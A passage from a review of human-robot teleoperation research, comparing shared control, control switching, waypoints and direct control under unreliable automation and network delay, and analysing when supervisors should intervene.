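More people found shared control easier than preferred it, because six people found it easier but still preferred switching. The other ten who preferred switching also found switching easier, and all 16 who preferred shared control found shared control easier. Of the 16 people who preferred switching, ten mentioned control as a reason. One wrote that with switching "it was always clear who was in control", and called shared control "a constant struggle".

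### Putting the correction into the plan

Participants felt that they were fighting the robot because their joystick input in HI-DWA affected the choice of the next movement but left the planned path unchanged. Soon after they let go of the joystick, the robot returned to its original path.

Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, therefore moved the person's input to an earlier stage, when the system plans its path. Their planner divides the ground into a grid and gives each cell a penalty from 0 to 255. Obstacles get 255, the cells around them somewhat less, and open ground 0. The planner looks for the path to the goal with the lowest total penalty. To correct the path, the person holds a trigger, moves the joystick left or right, sees the new offset on the screen and lets go. The software raises the penalty on the surrounding ground and leaves a low-penalty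 strip up to 5 metres to one side. The next path follows this strip for some distance.

If an obstacle blocks the middle of the valley, the software slightly lowers the penalty for the side the person chose, so the robot tends to pass on that side. The correction becomes part of the robot's plan, so it lasts longer than a nudge and the robot doesn't need to undo it.

The team tested the new method against control switching in two experiments, each with a final sample of 20 participants. People guided a simulated robot through a forest with pools of toxic waste that the robot could not detect. They could now adjust its speed with either method, and their commands took effect after one second. In the second experiment they also had to spot animals along the way and pick out matching pictures, because saving effort on driving is most useful when people have something else to do.

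| Experiment | Measure | Shared control | Control switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workload (0–100) | 48.5 | 50.9 |
| 1 | Time | 283 s | 287 s |
| 1 | Feeling of control | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 1 | Preferred by | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 2 | Workload (0–100) | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| 2 | Time | 324 s | 335 s |
| 2 | Feeling of control | 5.45 | 5.65 |
| 2 | Preferred by | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was the difference in participants' exposure to the waste. Shared control performed about as well as switching, but it did not reduce workload as the researchers had expected it to, even when people had a second task.

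### What twenty participants can show

In the first experiment, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in workload, calculated from the published test result, runs from about 10 points lower with shared control to about 5 points higher. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a reduction of 5 points, which might matter to someone who does this all day, remains quite possible. If the true reduction were 5 points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in four. The true reduction would have to be about 10 points, a fifth of the average score, for that chance to reach 80 percent.

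The same applies to speed. In the second experiment, the interval for shared control runs from about 37 seconds faster to 16 seconds slower. That is consistent with an 8 percent time reduction like the one in 2022, which would be about 27 seconds, but also with a slowdown of up to 5 percent.

Kalliokoski and colleagues argue that the methods are equivalent and that the lack of a difference isn't just due to low statistical power. They base this on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For workload, the factors were 0.21 and 0.18, meaning that the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. But this result depends on how large a difference they assumed. They used a standard Cauchy distribution, which assumes a 50% chance that the effect is larger than one standard deviation, or about 16 workload points in the first experiment.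 The Bayes factors are therefore good evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a small one.

The researchers also left out people who couldn't finish both tasks without taking off the headset, eight of 28 in the first experiment and four of 24 in the second. One participant said that switching caused less motion sickness, so the people most sensitive to the difference between the methods may be missing from the results.

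Preference is more consistent, with 37 of 72 participants across the three experiments choosing switching. This near-even split could mean that half the participants strongly prefer one method and half the other, or that most hardly care and answer almost at random because the question forces them to choose. The written comments suggest that some people care a lot, but they can't show how many.

### Four ways to grasp an object

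In the telepresence studies, the robot could drive well without help. *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping* (Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues, 2012) covers a harder job, in which 48 people used a mouse to make a robot pick up household objects. They couldn't see the robot directly and worked from a camera picture and a three-dimensional image of the scene. Each person used one of four strategies and had ten minutes in each of three settings: a cluttered table, the same table with fragile vases, and a narrow shelf.

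- **Direct control.** The person dragged arrows and rings on the screen, and the gripper followed in real time.
- **Waypoints.** The person positioned a virtual gripper and confirmed it. The real gripper then moved there in a straight line, and the person still had to make sure that it didn't hit anything on the way.
- **Grasp execution.** The person chose only the final position of the gripper, and the robot planned a path that avoided obstacles.
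- **Grasp planning.** The robot also suggested several grasps, which the person could accept or adjust.

People grasped an average of 3.71 objects per round with direct control, 3.11 with waypoints, 6.19 with grasp execution and 6.13 with grasp planning. Those who used grasp execution or grasp planning also had fewer major collisions than those who used direct control, although the robot's planner caused seven major collisions.

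Partial intervention through waypoints did poorly in the grasping experiment. The person gave up continuous control of the gripper but still had to work out a safe path for it, and also had to wait for each movement to finish. A waypoint easily frees a robot stuck at a wall because the robot can find its own way to the chosen point. In the grasping experiment, the large gain came only when the software took over the part that people found difficult, which was working out how to move a jointed arm without hitting anything.

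Adding grasp suggestions didn't help further. Some people trusted a suggestion because the software had checked it, without realizing it had checked only whether the arm could reach the position, not whether the grip would hold. Others distrusted good suggestions and adjusted them into bad ones. On the narrow shelf, people grasped more objects when they chose the grasp themselves.

Workload did not differ significantly between the strategies, even though people grasped nearly twice as many objects with two of them as with the others. Leeper and colleagues had expected the more automated strategies to feel easier. People may have used the help to grasp more objects in the ten minutes rather than to reduce their effort. The comparison was also less sensitive than in the telepresence studies, because each strategy had only about a dozen users and no user could compare two strategies directly.

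### Why people don't simply prefer the faster method

Participants most often cite a sense of control to explain their preferences. It was the main reason given in 2022 for preferring switching, and the students who chose timid help on easy tasks gave it too. It may also explain why the ten people preferred to drive the swarm-herding robot by hand even though that meant more work.

The ratings support it less clearly. In the 2022 study, people who preferred switching rated it as giving them more control, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the other participants rated the two methods almost the same. Several comments also mentioned being able to stop, which the robot did when people took over under switching, whereas under shared control it always kept driving towards the goal. But stopping probably wasn't the only reason for preferring switching, because in 2025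 participants could slow the robot to a halt with either method and rated their control about equally, yet their preferences still split evenly. In the second of those experiments, the researchers also gave participants a questionnaire on locus of control, the extent to which people believe that they determine what happens to them. The two groups scored almost the same, at 29.4 and 30.8, though with ten people in each group only a large difference would have shown up.

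Some of what people call control may be predictability. With a joystick, the robot goes where the person pushes, but a blended or assisted movement depends on a calculation the person can't see. Dragan and Srinivasa found that once the students had seen the robot make a mistake, they no longer trusted the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from its movements whether it was right. Yet some students followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising that they weren't in control, because it was doing what they intended. This is easier to explain if people want the robot to move as they expect than if they simply want authority over it.

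The 2025 interface is the main evidence against this explanation. It displayed the robot's path and the new offset, and its corrections lasted, yet it was no more popular than HI-DWA. But it also lacked HI-DWA's apparent advantage in effort, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of predictability. A better experiment would give all participants the same shared control but show only half of them the robot's next few seconds of movement. If shared control were more popular in that half, predictability would be the better explanation.

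Enjoyment and engagement may matter as well. One participant in the 2022 study found shared control easier but preferred switching, because with shared control "you can feel sleepy or over relaxed". The study also tested a third method, in which people steered the shared controller by moving a hand instead of the joystick. Although they rated it harder to use and more physically demanding than the joystick version, 15 of 32 liked it best, compared with nine for the joystick version and eight for switching. Some said it felt more real. The hand-steering method always came last, so novelty and practice may have made it more popular.

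The grasping experiment shows that people can stay interested without driving the robot by hand. On a boredom scale from 1 to 5, participants rated waypoints highest at 2.22, direct control at 1.56, and the two most automated strategies at about 1.5. Several said they were bored while the gripper moved slowly in a straight line to the place they had chosen. They were not bored when they watched the robot carry out a grasp it had planned itself.

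Predictability seems the most useful of these explanations for a designer, because it accounts for much of what participants say about control and suggests a change that doesn't add to their work. Engagement is harder to judge because people in the telepresence studies used each method for only about three to six minutes. Steering a robot by hand can be fun for that long, especially for a student trying it for the first time, but an operator seven hours into a shift may prefer the method that needs fewer corrections.

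## Does the best interface change when the automation errs or the connection lags?

High-level commands, such as waypoints, name an action or a place and depend on the robot to carry out the movements. They did well in experiments with reliable automation and kept most of their advantage with unreliable automation, as long as people could correct the errors easily. Direct control, such as driving with a joystick, depends on the connection. A one-second delay made it clearly slower and more demanding but hardly affected waypoints.

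### An interface built around the most common error

In *Design of a High-level Teleoperation Interface* (2020), White, Bisland and colleagues had 25 people at Worcester Polytechnic Institute use a humanoid robot to stack three cups into a pyramid. They moved the robot's arm directly with a gamepad. In a graphical interface, they clicked on a cup in the camera picture and then on where it should go, and the robot worked out the movements.

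The robot's most frequent error in this task was a failed grasp, so the researchers designed the interface around it. The software tracks a printed marker on each cup. If the marker stays at the same height when the robot tries to pick up the cup, the software reports an error and opens a window with three buttons. "Try again" repeats the grasp, "continue" carries on with the action, and "cancel" abandons it. The person checks the camera picture before choosing, and can press "continue" if the alarm is false. In a pilot study, the software caught more than 95 percent of failed grasps, but about 30 percent of its alarms were false because something had hidden the marker. The interface also has a reset button and hides any button that doesn't currently apply.

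When the researchers added no errors to the automation, people finished sooner with the graphical interface than with the gamepad and rated it better on all six NASA-TLX workload scales. The researchers then made the robot misjudge the cup's position in 15, 30 or 45 percent of pickups. Completion times rose and varied more as errors became more frequent, but frustration was the only workload scale that differed significantly, and only between the 15 and 45 percent conditions.

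Arithmetic suggests why the extra errors add time but not much work for the person. If every attempt fails independently with the same probability, picking up three cups takes an average of 3.5 attempts at a 15 percent error rate and 5.5 at 45 percent. The robot therefore makes about two more attempts, and the person clicks about two more times.

Preferences barely changed as the error rate rose. Of the 25 participants, 19 preferred the graphical interface at error rates up to 30 percent, and only one of them switched to the gamepad at 45 percent.

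The study is weaker evidence for the error window than it looks, because White and colleagues did not test the same interface without the window. The task was so short that participants might have tolerated the errors without the window. All the deliberate errors were also of a kind the window could fix. Participants used the gamepad only in the first experiment, so by the end they had much more practice with the graphical interface.

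### Errors that take more work to correct

Three years later, the same laboratory tested errors that a single click could not fix. Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 13 people use a robot arm to sort three objects into coloured boxes in a given order. In manual control, the arm copied the person's hand movements. In what the researchers call shared control, the person moved the arm close to an object or a box, and the robot did the precise grasping or placing. This is closer to control switching than to blending, because the person and the robot take turns moving the arm. In supervisory control, the robot did the whole task, and the person confirmed its actions or took over to correct them.

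All 13 people first used the three modes with automation that made no errors.

| Average | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Distance the gripper travelled | 4.5 m | 3.1 m | 1.9 m |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Usability (0–100) | 57 | 77 | 93 |
| Visual engagement | 71% | 63% | 48% |
| Physical engagement | 76% | 82% | 19% |

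Visual engagement is the share of the task that people spent looking at the relevant parts of the screen, and physical engagement is how active their arms were. Twelve of the 13 preferred supervisory control. Their low engagement is partly the purpose of automation, since they don't need to hold up an arm while the robot works, but it may make errors harder to catch. Some participants rated shared and supervisory control similarly because they felt better able to notice and respond to errors with shared control.

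The same people then repeated the task in the shared and supervisory modes, with the robot making one, two or three errors in its six actions. In a grasping or placing error, the robot missed the object or put it down slightly off target. In a sequence error, it went for the wrong object or the wrong box. People could undo an action or take over by hand, but only before the robot completed the mistake. Sequence errors generally took more work to correct, because the arm had to travel to a different object or box.

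With three sequence errors, people took longer and did more physical work in both modes. Three grasping or placing errors had this effect only under supervisory control. Mental workload, estimated from pupil size and eye movements, did not change significantly with the number of errors. Of the 78 trials in each mode, five failed with shared control and seven with supervisory control. This difference is too small to show that low engagement caused people to miss errors.

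Opinions shifted more than they had in 2020. Of the 13 people, 12 still preferred supervisory control if errors were occasional, but only five did if errors were frequent, when another five preferred manual control. Some people stopped using the automation for most of the task, while others let it carry out nearly every action and took over only to correct it. Twelve also said they would rather use the automation when it missed a grasp than when it confused the order.

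In the cup-stacking study, only one person switched to direct control even when 45 percent of pickups went wrong. Errors affected a larger share of the actions in the sorting study, up to three out of six, which may explain some of the difference. The effort needed to correct an error probably matters too. People stacking cups clicked once and the robot tried again, whereas Lin and colleagues' participants often had to move the arm themselves. Three of the 13 complained that switching to a lower level of automation was tedious. The comparison is rough because the robots, tasks and questions differed, but it fits earlier findings, summarised in *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), that people tend to reject a highly autonomous robot if it makes more errors.

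Neither Worcester study tested direct control again alongside the unreliable automation, so they don't show how often the automation would have to err before people finished sooner with direct control.

### Why delay harms direct control

A slow connection causes trouble even if the robot makes no mistakes. Suppose a supervisor wants to turn a robot to face a doorway. The robot turns at 30 degrees per second. Its pictures take half a second to reach the supervisor, and the supervisor's commands take another half second to reach the robot.

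1. The robot comes into line with the doorway but keeps turning, because the supervisor hasn't seen this yet.
2. Half a second later, the picture shows the robot facing the doorway. By now it points 15 degrees past it.
3. The supervisor lets go of the joystick. The robot turns another 15 degrees before the command arrives.
4. The supervisor sees that the robot is 30 degrees off and turns it back, again lets go when the picture looks right, and overshoots by 30 degrees on the other side.

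When the connection lags, the supervisor is correcting a past state of the robot. The overshoot equals the turning speed multiplied by the total delay, and the supervisor's reaction time adds to the overshoot. With a total delay of one second, slowing the turn to 10 degrees per second would reduce the overshoot to 10 degrees. The supervisor could also learn to let go of the control early, which takes practice, or push it briefly and wait for the picture to catch up. Turning slowly and pausing for the picture both make the task slower.

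Delay matters more at higher speeds. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour) travels 2.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. If pictures take 250 milliseconds to reach the driver and commands take another 250 to reach the vehicle, it travels 5 metres before the driver's response to a picture can take effect, even if the driver reacts instantly.

Waypoints work despite delay because the chosen place doesn't move while the message travels, and the robot can then steer there using its own sensors, without the network. A one-second delay makes the robot start a second late, whereas under direct control it would delay every correction. This only works if the software stores the waypoint as a point on the map. If it stored "three metres ahead" and the robot was moving at one metre per second, a one-second delay would make the robot aim a metre too far. A waypoint also doesn't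 protect anyone who steps in front of the robot after it sent the picture the operator is looking at. The robot has to detect the person itself, because a remote emergency stop is delayed like any other command.

### How much delay is too much?

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested shorter delays. Ten people used a joystick to drive a simulated robot along a route, with their commands delayed by 0 to 500 milliseconds. As the delay grew, they drove more slowly and strayed farther from the route. Both measures first worsened significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The participants' brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a pattern that previous studies had linked to higher mental workload.

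These thresholds are approximate. The researchers compared each delay with the next one up, and with ten people, a steady decline can be significant at one step and not at another by chance. They suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay because nothing changed significantly between 400 and 500, but performance could have levelled off at an unacceptable level. A delay that is tolerable for a slow indoor robot may also be far too long for a car.

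*Towards an immersive user interface for waypoint navigation of mobile robots* (Baker, Bridgwater and colleagues, 2020) compared direct control with waypoints, both with no delay and with a one-second delay. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and guided a simulated robot past barrels, pillars and other fixed obstacles. With direct control, they steered with a thumb pad while the software prevented collisions. With waypoints, they pointed a hand controller at the ground and confirmed the spot, and the robot planned its own path there. Three of the 37 participants felt too sick to finish, so the analysis covered the other 34.

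Without a delay, completion times did not differ significantly between direct control and waypoints. With the delay, people finished significantly sooner with waypoints. Among those who started with direct control, its usability score fell from 87 to 62 out of 100 with the delay, while the waypoint score fell only from 87 to 84. People also rated their workload lower with waypoints, especially with the delay. A few even preferred having the delay when they used waypoints because it gave them more time to think.

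As a second task, participants pressed a button whenever an arrow appeared. Their response times did not differ significantly between the methods, so there is no objective evidence here that waypoints freed attention for other work. Baker and colleagues suggest that choosing a waypoint takes a short burst of concentration, which delays the response to any arrow that appears during it. A task done between waypoints, such as searching the area for objects, might show a benefit that the arrow task did not.

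Even without a delay, 28 of the 34 participants preferred waypoints, and with a delay all 34 did. In an optional extra round, the 22 people who could switch freely between the methods used waypoints 94.8 percent of the time. By contrast, preferences split almost evenly in Kalliokoski and colleagues' telepresence experiments, which had a one-second delay. Those robots drove themselves most of the way under either method, so people had much less steering to do through the delay. Baker and colleagues' direct control left all the driving to the participant, so their experiment is better evidence about driving a whole route than about a brief rescue. Their obstacles also never moved, and in a real building the robot might fail to reach the waypoint.

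### A better way to control the robot by hand

Many experiments compare partial intervention to manual control with a joystick or gamepad, so their results also depend on how good the manual control is. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Bristol controlled a robot arm in Genoa with a round-trip delay of under 100 milliseconds. The task was to wipe a surface as if sampling it for contamination, a job done in nuclear plants.

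The joystick's angle set the arm's speed. With the touchscreen, people moved a finger across the live picture and the arm followed it across the surface, while the robot regulated how hard the arm pressed. In a third mode, one click made the robot play back the whole task. The researchers call this supervisory control, but they included it to show how low workload could go. It requires a task that is completely known in advance and doesn't change, so it can't show how people would supervise a robot that makes errors.

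The median completion time fell from 5.38 minutes with the joystick to 2.50 with the touchscreen. On a wavy path, people covered 90.7 percent of the target area with the touchscreen and 84.1 percent with the joystick, and they wiped less of the surface outside it. Average workload was 52 with the joystick, 43 with the touchscreen and 31 with one-click playback. People still steered the arm themselves with the touchscreen, but it lowered workload by nine points from the joystick's level, compared with 21 for full playback.

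The trust results are harder to interpret. The researchers write that one-click control produced the highest trust. But in their statistical model, the joystick scores 0.06 above the touchscreen on the trust index and one-click control only 0.04 above it, which would make the joystick the most trusted. The model's figures for the joystick's lead over the touchscreen also conflict. The researchers give a 94 percent probability that the lead is real, but their 95 percent interval of 0.01 to 0.11 is entirely above zero, which implies a probability of at least 95 percent. The index itself combines task performance with bodily signals such as facial temperature, so it may reflect success or stress as much as trust. The speed and workload results are better grounds for choosing between these interfaces.

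Two other studies also improved direct control. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), six people used a hand controller to fix three kinds of fault in an automated laboratory. They finished about 26 seconds sooner on average when the controls for moving and turning the gripper were separate. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) describes a two-armed robot whose software detects when the arms enter an unfamiliar state and pushes the operator's controls back towards a normal one. Operators succeeded in at least 98 percent of attempts, compared with about 80 percent using other control systems. Such improvements narrow the gap between direct control and high-level commands, but they don't remove the overshoot that comes with a long delay.

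### Cheap corrections first

The studies of unreliable automation suggest that designers should find out which failures are common, provide a correction for each that takes the supervisor little effort, and keep direct control for the other failures.

How much time a retry button saves depends on the mix of failures. Suppose a robot fails 20 times in a shift, a retry takes 10 seconds of the supervisor's attention, and a rescue by hand takes 120. Rescuing the robot by hand every time would take 2,400 seconds. If a retry fixes 18 of the failures and the supervisor fixes the other two by hand, the total drops to 420 seconds. If a retry fixes only two, the total is 2,180 seconds, a saving of less than a tenth. Designers therefore need records of real failures, and have to update them whenever the robot moves to a new place or gets new software.

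Recent systems can attempt many of these corrections before a person intervenes. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that draw on a library of recoveries, such as standing a fallen game tile upright or pushing down a ring that has caught on a peg. A vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text, monitors the camera images, picks a recovery and then checks whether the robot can resume. If nothing in the library works, a person demonstrates the solution. Across four tasks, adding the recoveries raised successes from 62 to 70 in 80 trials. The gain is promising but small, and chance could account for part of it. During data collection, a person also performed the whole next attempt after two interventions in a row, a rule that helps prevent the robot from getting stuck in a cycle of small corrections.

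Failures that nobody foresaw are harder for an interface to handle. In the cup-stacking interface, if a cup falls over and its marker faces the table, the software can no longer find the cup, so it has no target for "try again". If the robot instead lifts a cup correctly and then knocks over the pyramid, the marker's height has changed as expected, so no window opens. The supervisor has to notice the failure and needs a way to act that doesn't depend on the software recognising it.

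Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, tested whether people could help stuck robots by controlling them directly. Two robots had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish, following a plan from a language model. Working alone, they delivered nothing, and one typical fault was to keep searching for an object without detecting that the robot had dropped it. When the robots could ask for help, the 12 participants took over the arm through a headset, fixed the problem so the robots could continue, and reported in words what they had done. The average rose to 1.6 pieces, compared with 2.7 when people controlled both robots throughout. That difference was not statistically significant, and all participants did the conditions in the same order.

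Some rescues also went wrong. When asked for help, some people typed instructions instead of taking over, and the robot could not interpret the instructions. These people wanted an easier way to correct the robot than controlling it directly, but the system didn't have one that worked. Others made mistakes with the arm, and the two robots collided.

Direct control can also fail. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), manual attempts failed mainly because operators misaligned the tool or asked the arm to reach a position it couldn't. Automatic attempts more often failed because the robot misjudged where things were or picked the wrong target. Taking over can solve a perception problem if the person can see what the robot can't, but it doesn't extend the arm's reach. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a robot whose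 operator can step in when its automatic recovery fails. In one of 20 manual trials, the operator made the robot collide with itself.

Unforeseen failures are hardest to fix on a slow connection, because the control method used as a last resort is also the one that delay affects most. None of these experiments combined a long delay with automation that made errors, so the best interface for that situation is unknown. One candidate is a button that moves the gripper a small, fixed distance. Lin and colleagues suggest adding such steps to make corrections easier, though they didn't test them. The operator could free a jammed tool two centimetres at a time, and the robot would finish each step by itself even if the next picture arrived late.

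## When should a supervisor step in, and who should start it?

A supervisor who sees that a robot has stopped can help straight away or wait to see whether it frees itself. Helping takes time and may interrupt a robot that was about to recover. Waiting loses little time if the robot soon moves again, but if it can't recover, the time spent waiting is wasted. Some people take over robots that need no help, and others do nothing while a system is plainly failing.

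### Help now or wait?

Suppose that helping causes a loss of *K*, each second of being stuck causes a loss of *c*, and the system frees itself at a constant rate of *r* per second. Without help, it stays stuck for 1/*r* seconds on average, so waiting causes an average loss of *c*/*r*. The supervisor should help if *K* is smaller than *c*/*r*.

For a robot in a tunnel, these costs can all be measured in seconds of lost exploration, so *c* = 1. If the robot frees itself at a rate of 0.1 per second, the average wait is 10 seconds. Working out the problem and placing a waypoint might take 30 seconds, so the supervisor should wait. If the rate is 0.01 per second, the average wait is 100 seconds and the supervisor should help at once.

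The rule has an awkward consequence. With a constant rate, a robot that has been stuck for five minutes is as likely to free itself in the next second as one that has just stopped. A supervisor who was right to wait at first would have to go on waiting forever. In practice, supervisors don't know what kind of halt they are looking at, and the delay itself is evidence. As an illustration, suppose that half of all halts resolve themselves at a rate of 0.1 per second and the other half never do. After 20 seconds without progress, the chance that this halt is one that resolves itself is

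0.5 × *e*⁻² / (0.5 × *e*⁻² + 0.5) ≈ 0.12.

So 20 seconds of standing still cuts the chance from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

A supervisor can use the same numbers to decide how long to wait. Each extra second of waiting adds a second of delay, but it avoids the 30-second rescue if the robot frees itself during that second. The probability of this is 0.1 times the chance that the halt will resolve itself at all. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while that chance is above one third, and it falls to one third after about 7 seconds. If the rescue took 60 seconds, the supervisor should wait about 16 seconds, and if it took 20 seconds or less, there would be no reason to wait.

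However, the exact moment makes little difference within the first 20 seconds. If a rescue takes 30 seconds, the average delay is 30 seconds when the supervisor helps at once, 28.5 when they wait 7 seconds, and 31.4 when they wait 20. Waiting a minute raises the average to 50. If nobody ever helps, half of the robots stay stuck until the mission ends.

In real missions, the downsides of staying stuck and of helping both vary. Being stuck is worse when time is running out or the robot is sliding towards a drop. Helping has a bigger downside when the supervisor is busy with another robot, and a very large one if the rescue goes wrong.

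### Novices and experts in the tunnels

Jiang and colleagues used the experiment with the simulated tunnel robot to study how experience affects this decision. Their 27 participants were staff and doctoral students at CSIRO and Monash University. Eleven were novices, eleven knew something about robotics but not this simulator, and five were experts. The robot's movements came from a recording, so everyone saw the same run until they placed their one waypoint.

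The designers built a point of failure into each of the four tunnels. The robot got stuck in a narrow passage in the first and at a dead end in the second. In the third, it turned away from an unexplored tunnel. In the fourth, it struggled with a slope and then got stuck near an obstacle. The researchers' reference was the moment when the robot had been stuck at the point of failure for ten seconds.

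Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They mostly reacted to visible signs, such as a robot that had stopped, was close to a wall or was retracing its path. People with more experience gave the robot time to recover on its own. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes found a solution in that time. Experience seems to help people estimate *r* better, though still imperfectly. After the second tunnel, one expert said the robot looked as if it would have returned to the most efficient task if they had been more patient.

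Novices intervened early and confidently, but their waypoints did not significantly increase the area covered (p = 0.13), and some reduced it. This doesn't prove that they intervened too soon, because they might have placed equally bad waypoints after waiting longer. Experts also pointed the robot away from the trouble, while novices and intermediates often set the waypoint at an angle that led to detours, and in the first tunnel they sent the robot into the narrow passage.

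The third tunnel is the clearest case against stepping in early, because the robot covered more ground alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a longer tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Each participant had only one waypoint, so anyone who had already used theirs could not correct the mistake, though in a real mission they could have placed another.

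The comparison between groups is weaker than the published p-values suggest. There were only five experts, so one unusual person could shift their average considerably. The analysis also treats the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them. For the area covered, the comparisons between individual groups gave p-values below 0.001, which are hard to reconcile with the overall test's p = 0.036.

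Afterwards, all but two participants, who had no preference, said they would help if the robot asked. Most also wanted the robot to start the exchange (16 or 17 of the 27, inferred from the published test result). Jiang and colleagues conclude that novices need explicit requests while experts prefer to decide for themselves. That is plausible, but expertise did not significantly affect this preference.

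### Evidence from the Subterranean Challenge

In Robinson and colleagues' field trials, which were modeled on the Subterranean Challenge, operators could step in as often as they liked. Four of the 16 missions took place in caves and had no autonomous missions for comparison. The other 12 took place on an outdoor course and formed six pairs. In each pair, the same operator first directed the robots, then watched them search for the same 16 objects without help.

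| Missions | Objects found with an operator directing | Objects found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |

The right-hand column adds up to 79. The published total of 81 seems to include two objects from Mission 8 that the operator submitted after the half hour ended.

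Seven of the eleven objects that separate the two columns come from a single pair. In Mission 6, an extra obstacle created a narrow gap. One robot got through it but didn't continue, because the software generated no task on the other side. The operator thought a short stretch of manual driving or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. One of the three robots was also switched off for about seven minutes after it caught on a temporary fence, so the narrow gap may not explain the whole shortfall. In the other five pairs, the robots found as many objects alone as with an operator, or almost as many.

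This fits the timing calculation quite well. The robots usually recovered or found another way, and help gained little. Occasionally they did not, and a few seconds of help would have been worth half a mission.

The operators drew a similar lesson from watching the robots. After Mission 8, one said the robots had reinforced the view that he should "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". He recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators had lost confidence in the robots, taken over and rolled them, damaging the hardware. He still took over sometimes, for example when one robot had fallen, another was making slow progress and time was running out. His colleague admitted that he had felt more need to intervene one day because robot troubles had put him in a bad mood.

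Biggie and colleagues describe in detail the five interventions in their team's 60-minute final run. The supervisor drove a robot by hand each time.

| Purpose | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a narrow cave corridor | 4 min | Led to new objects |
| Get through fog in a tunnel | 10 min | Led to new objects |
| Turn a robot back from the course exit | 24 s | Precaution |
| Walk a robot down a staircase | 3 min 20 s | Failed because the connection kept dropping |
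| Turn a robot back from the course exit | 21 s | Precaution |

Only the first two had a significant effect, together leading to eight of the team's 18 points. The text attributes six of these to the fog and two to the corridor, but the accompanying table reverses the numbers. The two precautions were probably unnecessary, since the software already treated the area outside the exit as explored.

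The fog shows why a supervisor may be right to step in before a robot is strictly stuck. The robot couldn't plan a path through the fog, but the supervisor could follow the camera picture. When the supervisor took over, the robot had already planned a route towards unexplored ground elsewhere on the course. Nobody knows how many points that route would have earned, so the interventions may have added fewer than the eight points the robots scored after them.

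The five interventions took 18 minutes, almost a third of the run. The supervisor also missed three objects that had appeared in the information from the robots. Biggie and colleagues attribute these misses to high workload. They don't link them to the driving, but the time a supervisor spends at the joystick is part of *K*.

### What happens when people have to notice for themselves

In all of these missions, the supervisor had to notice the trouble. This human-started help fails if the supervisor is looking elsewhere. One of Robinson and colleagues' operators said he wanted an alert for motor faults, because he couldn't know a robot had one until he checked on it and saw that it hadn't moved.

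People may also fail to act even when they are paying attention. In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) studied a virtual character that listens to someone talk, for example about a holiday, and responds with short questions and remarks. A remote operator could take over and speak through the character when the conversation faltered. In pilot experiments, operators decided for themselves when to take over, and nearly half never did, even during long silences. The people talking to the character rated these conversations no better than ones with the automated character alone.

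Kawai and colleagues suggest that the operators didn't step in because they were new to the system, felt it was rude to interrupt, or couldn't tell when to help. Interrupting a robot in a tunnel isn't socially awkward, so operators of other systems may be less reluctant. Still, these operators never helped, though nobody had told them to hold back, and never helping is the worst policy under the timing calculation.

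The researchers then changed to system-started help. The software displayed a prompt, with a reason, under any of four conditions:

- the user had been silent for more than four seconds;
- the user's last two turns had each been shorter than 20 characters;
- the character's last three responses had been stock phrases such as "I see";
- its last four responses had contained neither an emotional reaction nor a follow-up question.

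Operators could now take over only after a prompt. In the main experiment, 20 people talked to the automated character, 20 to the character with prompted takeovers, and 20 to a person speaking through the character throughout. Each conversation lasted eight minutes. The operator took over a median of 4.5 times and spoke for an average of 18.5 seconds in total. People rated the character with takeovers significantly higher than the automated one for empathy and interest, but not for naturalness, timing or overall satisfaction. The full-time human did best on every measure. Of the 16 people who had a takeover, 12 agreed that it improved the conversation.

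A few seconds of well-placed help therefore made some difference. The study offers weaker evidence about who should start the help, because one person who knew the experiment's aim handled all the prompted conversations, while the pilot operators were unfamiliar with the system. A fairer test would give trained operators the same interface with and without prompts.

### An alert that made people more patient

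Alerts can also discourage people from stepping in. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people monitored recordings of three, five, seven and nine driverless cars for 15 minutes each. The cars stopped occasionally, usually for about 20 seconds, and participants had to decide which ones were stuck and hand those over to an imaginary colleague. For each car they saw the road ahead, a stopwatch timing each stop, a short message giving the reason for it, and a coloured border. Green meant the car was moving, and red meant it might not be able to continue. Amber appeared after ten seconds at a standstill and meant the stop was probably temporary.

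To test the amber alert, the researchers left it out for one long stop in each session, so the border did not change. People intervened significantly more often without the alert, both at stops that needed help (p = 0.004) and at stops that didn't (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected people to overlook more cars that needed help.

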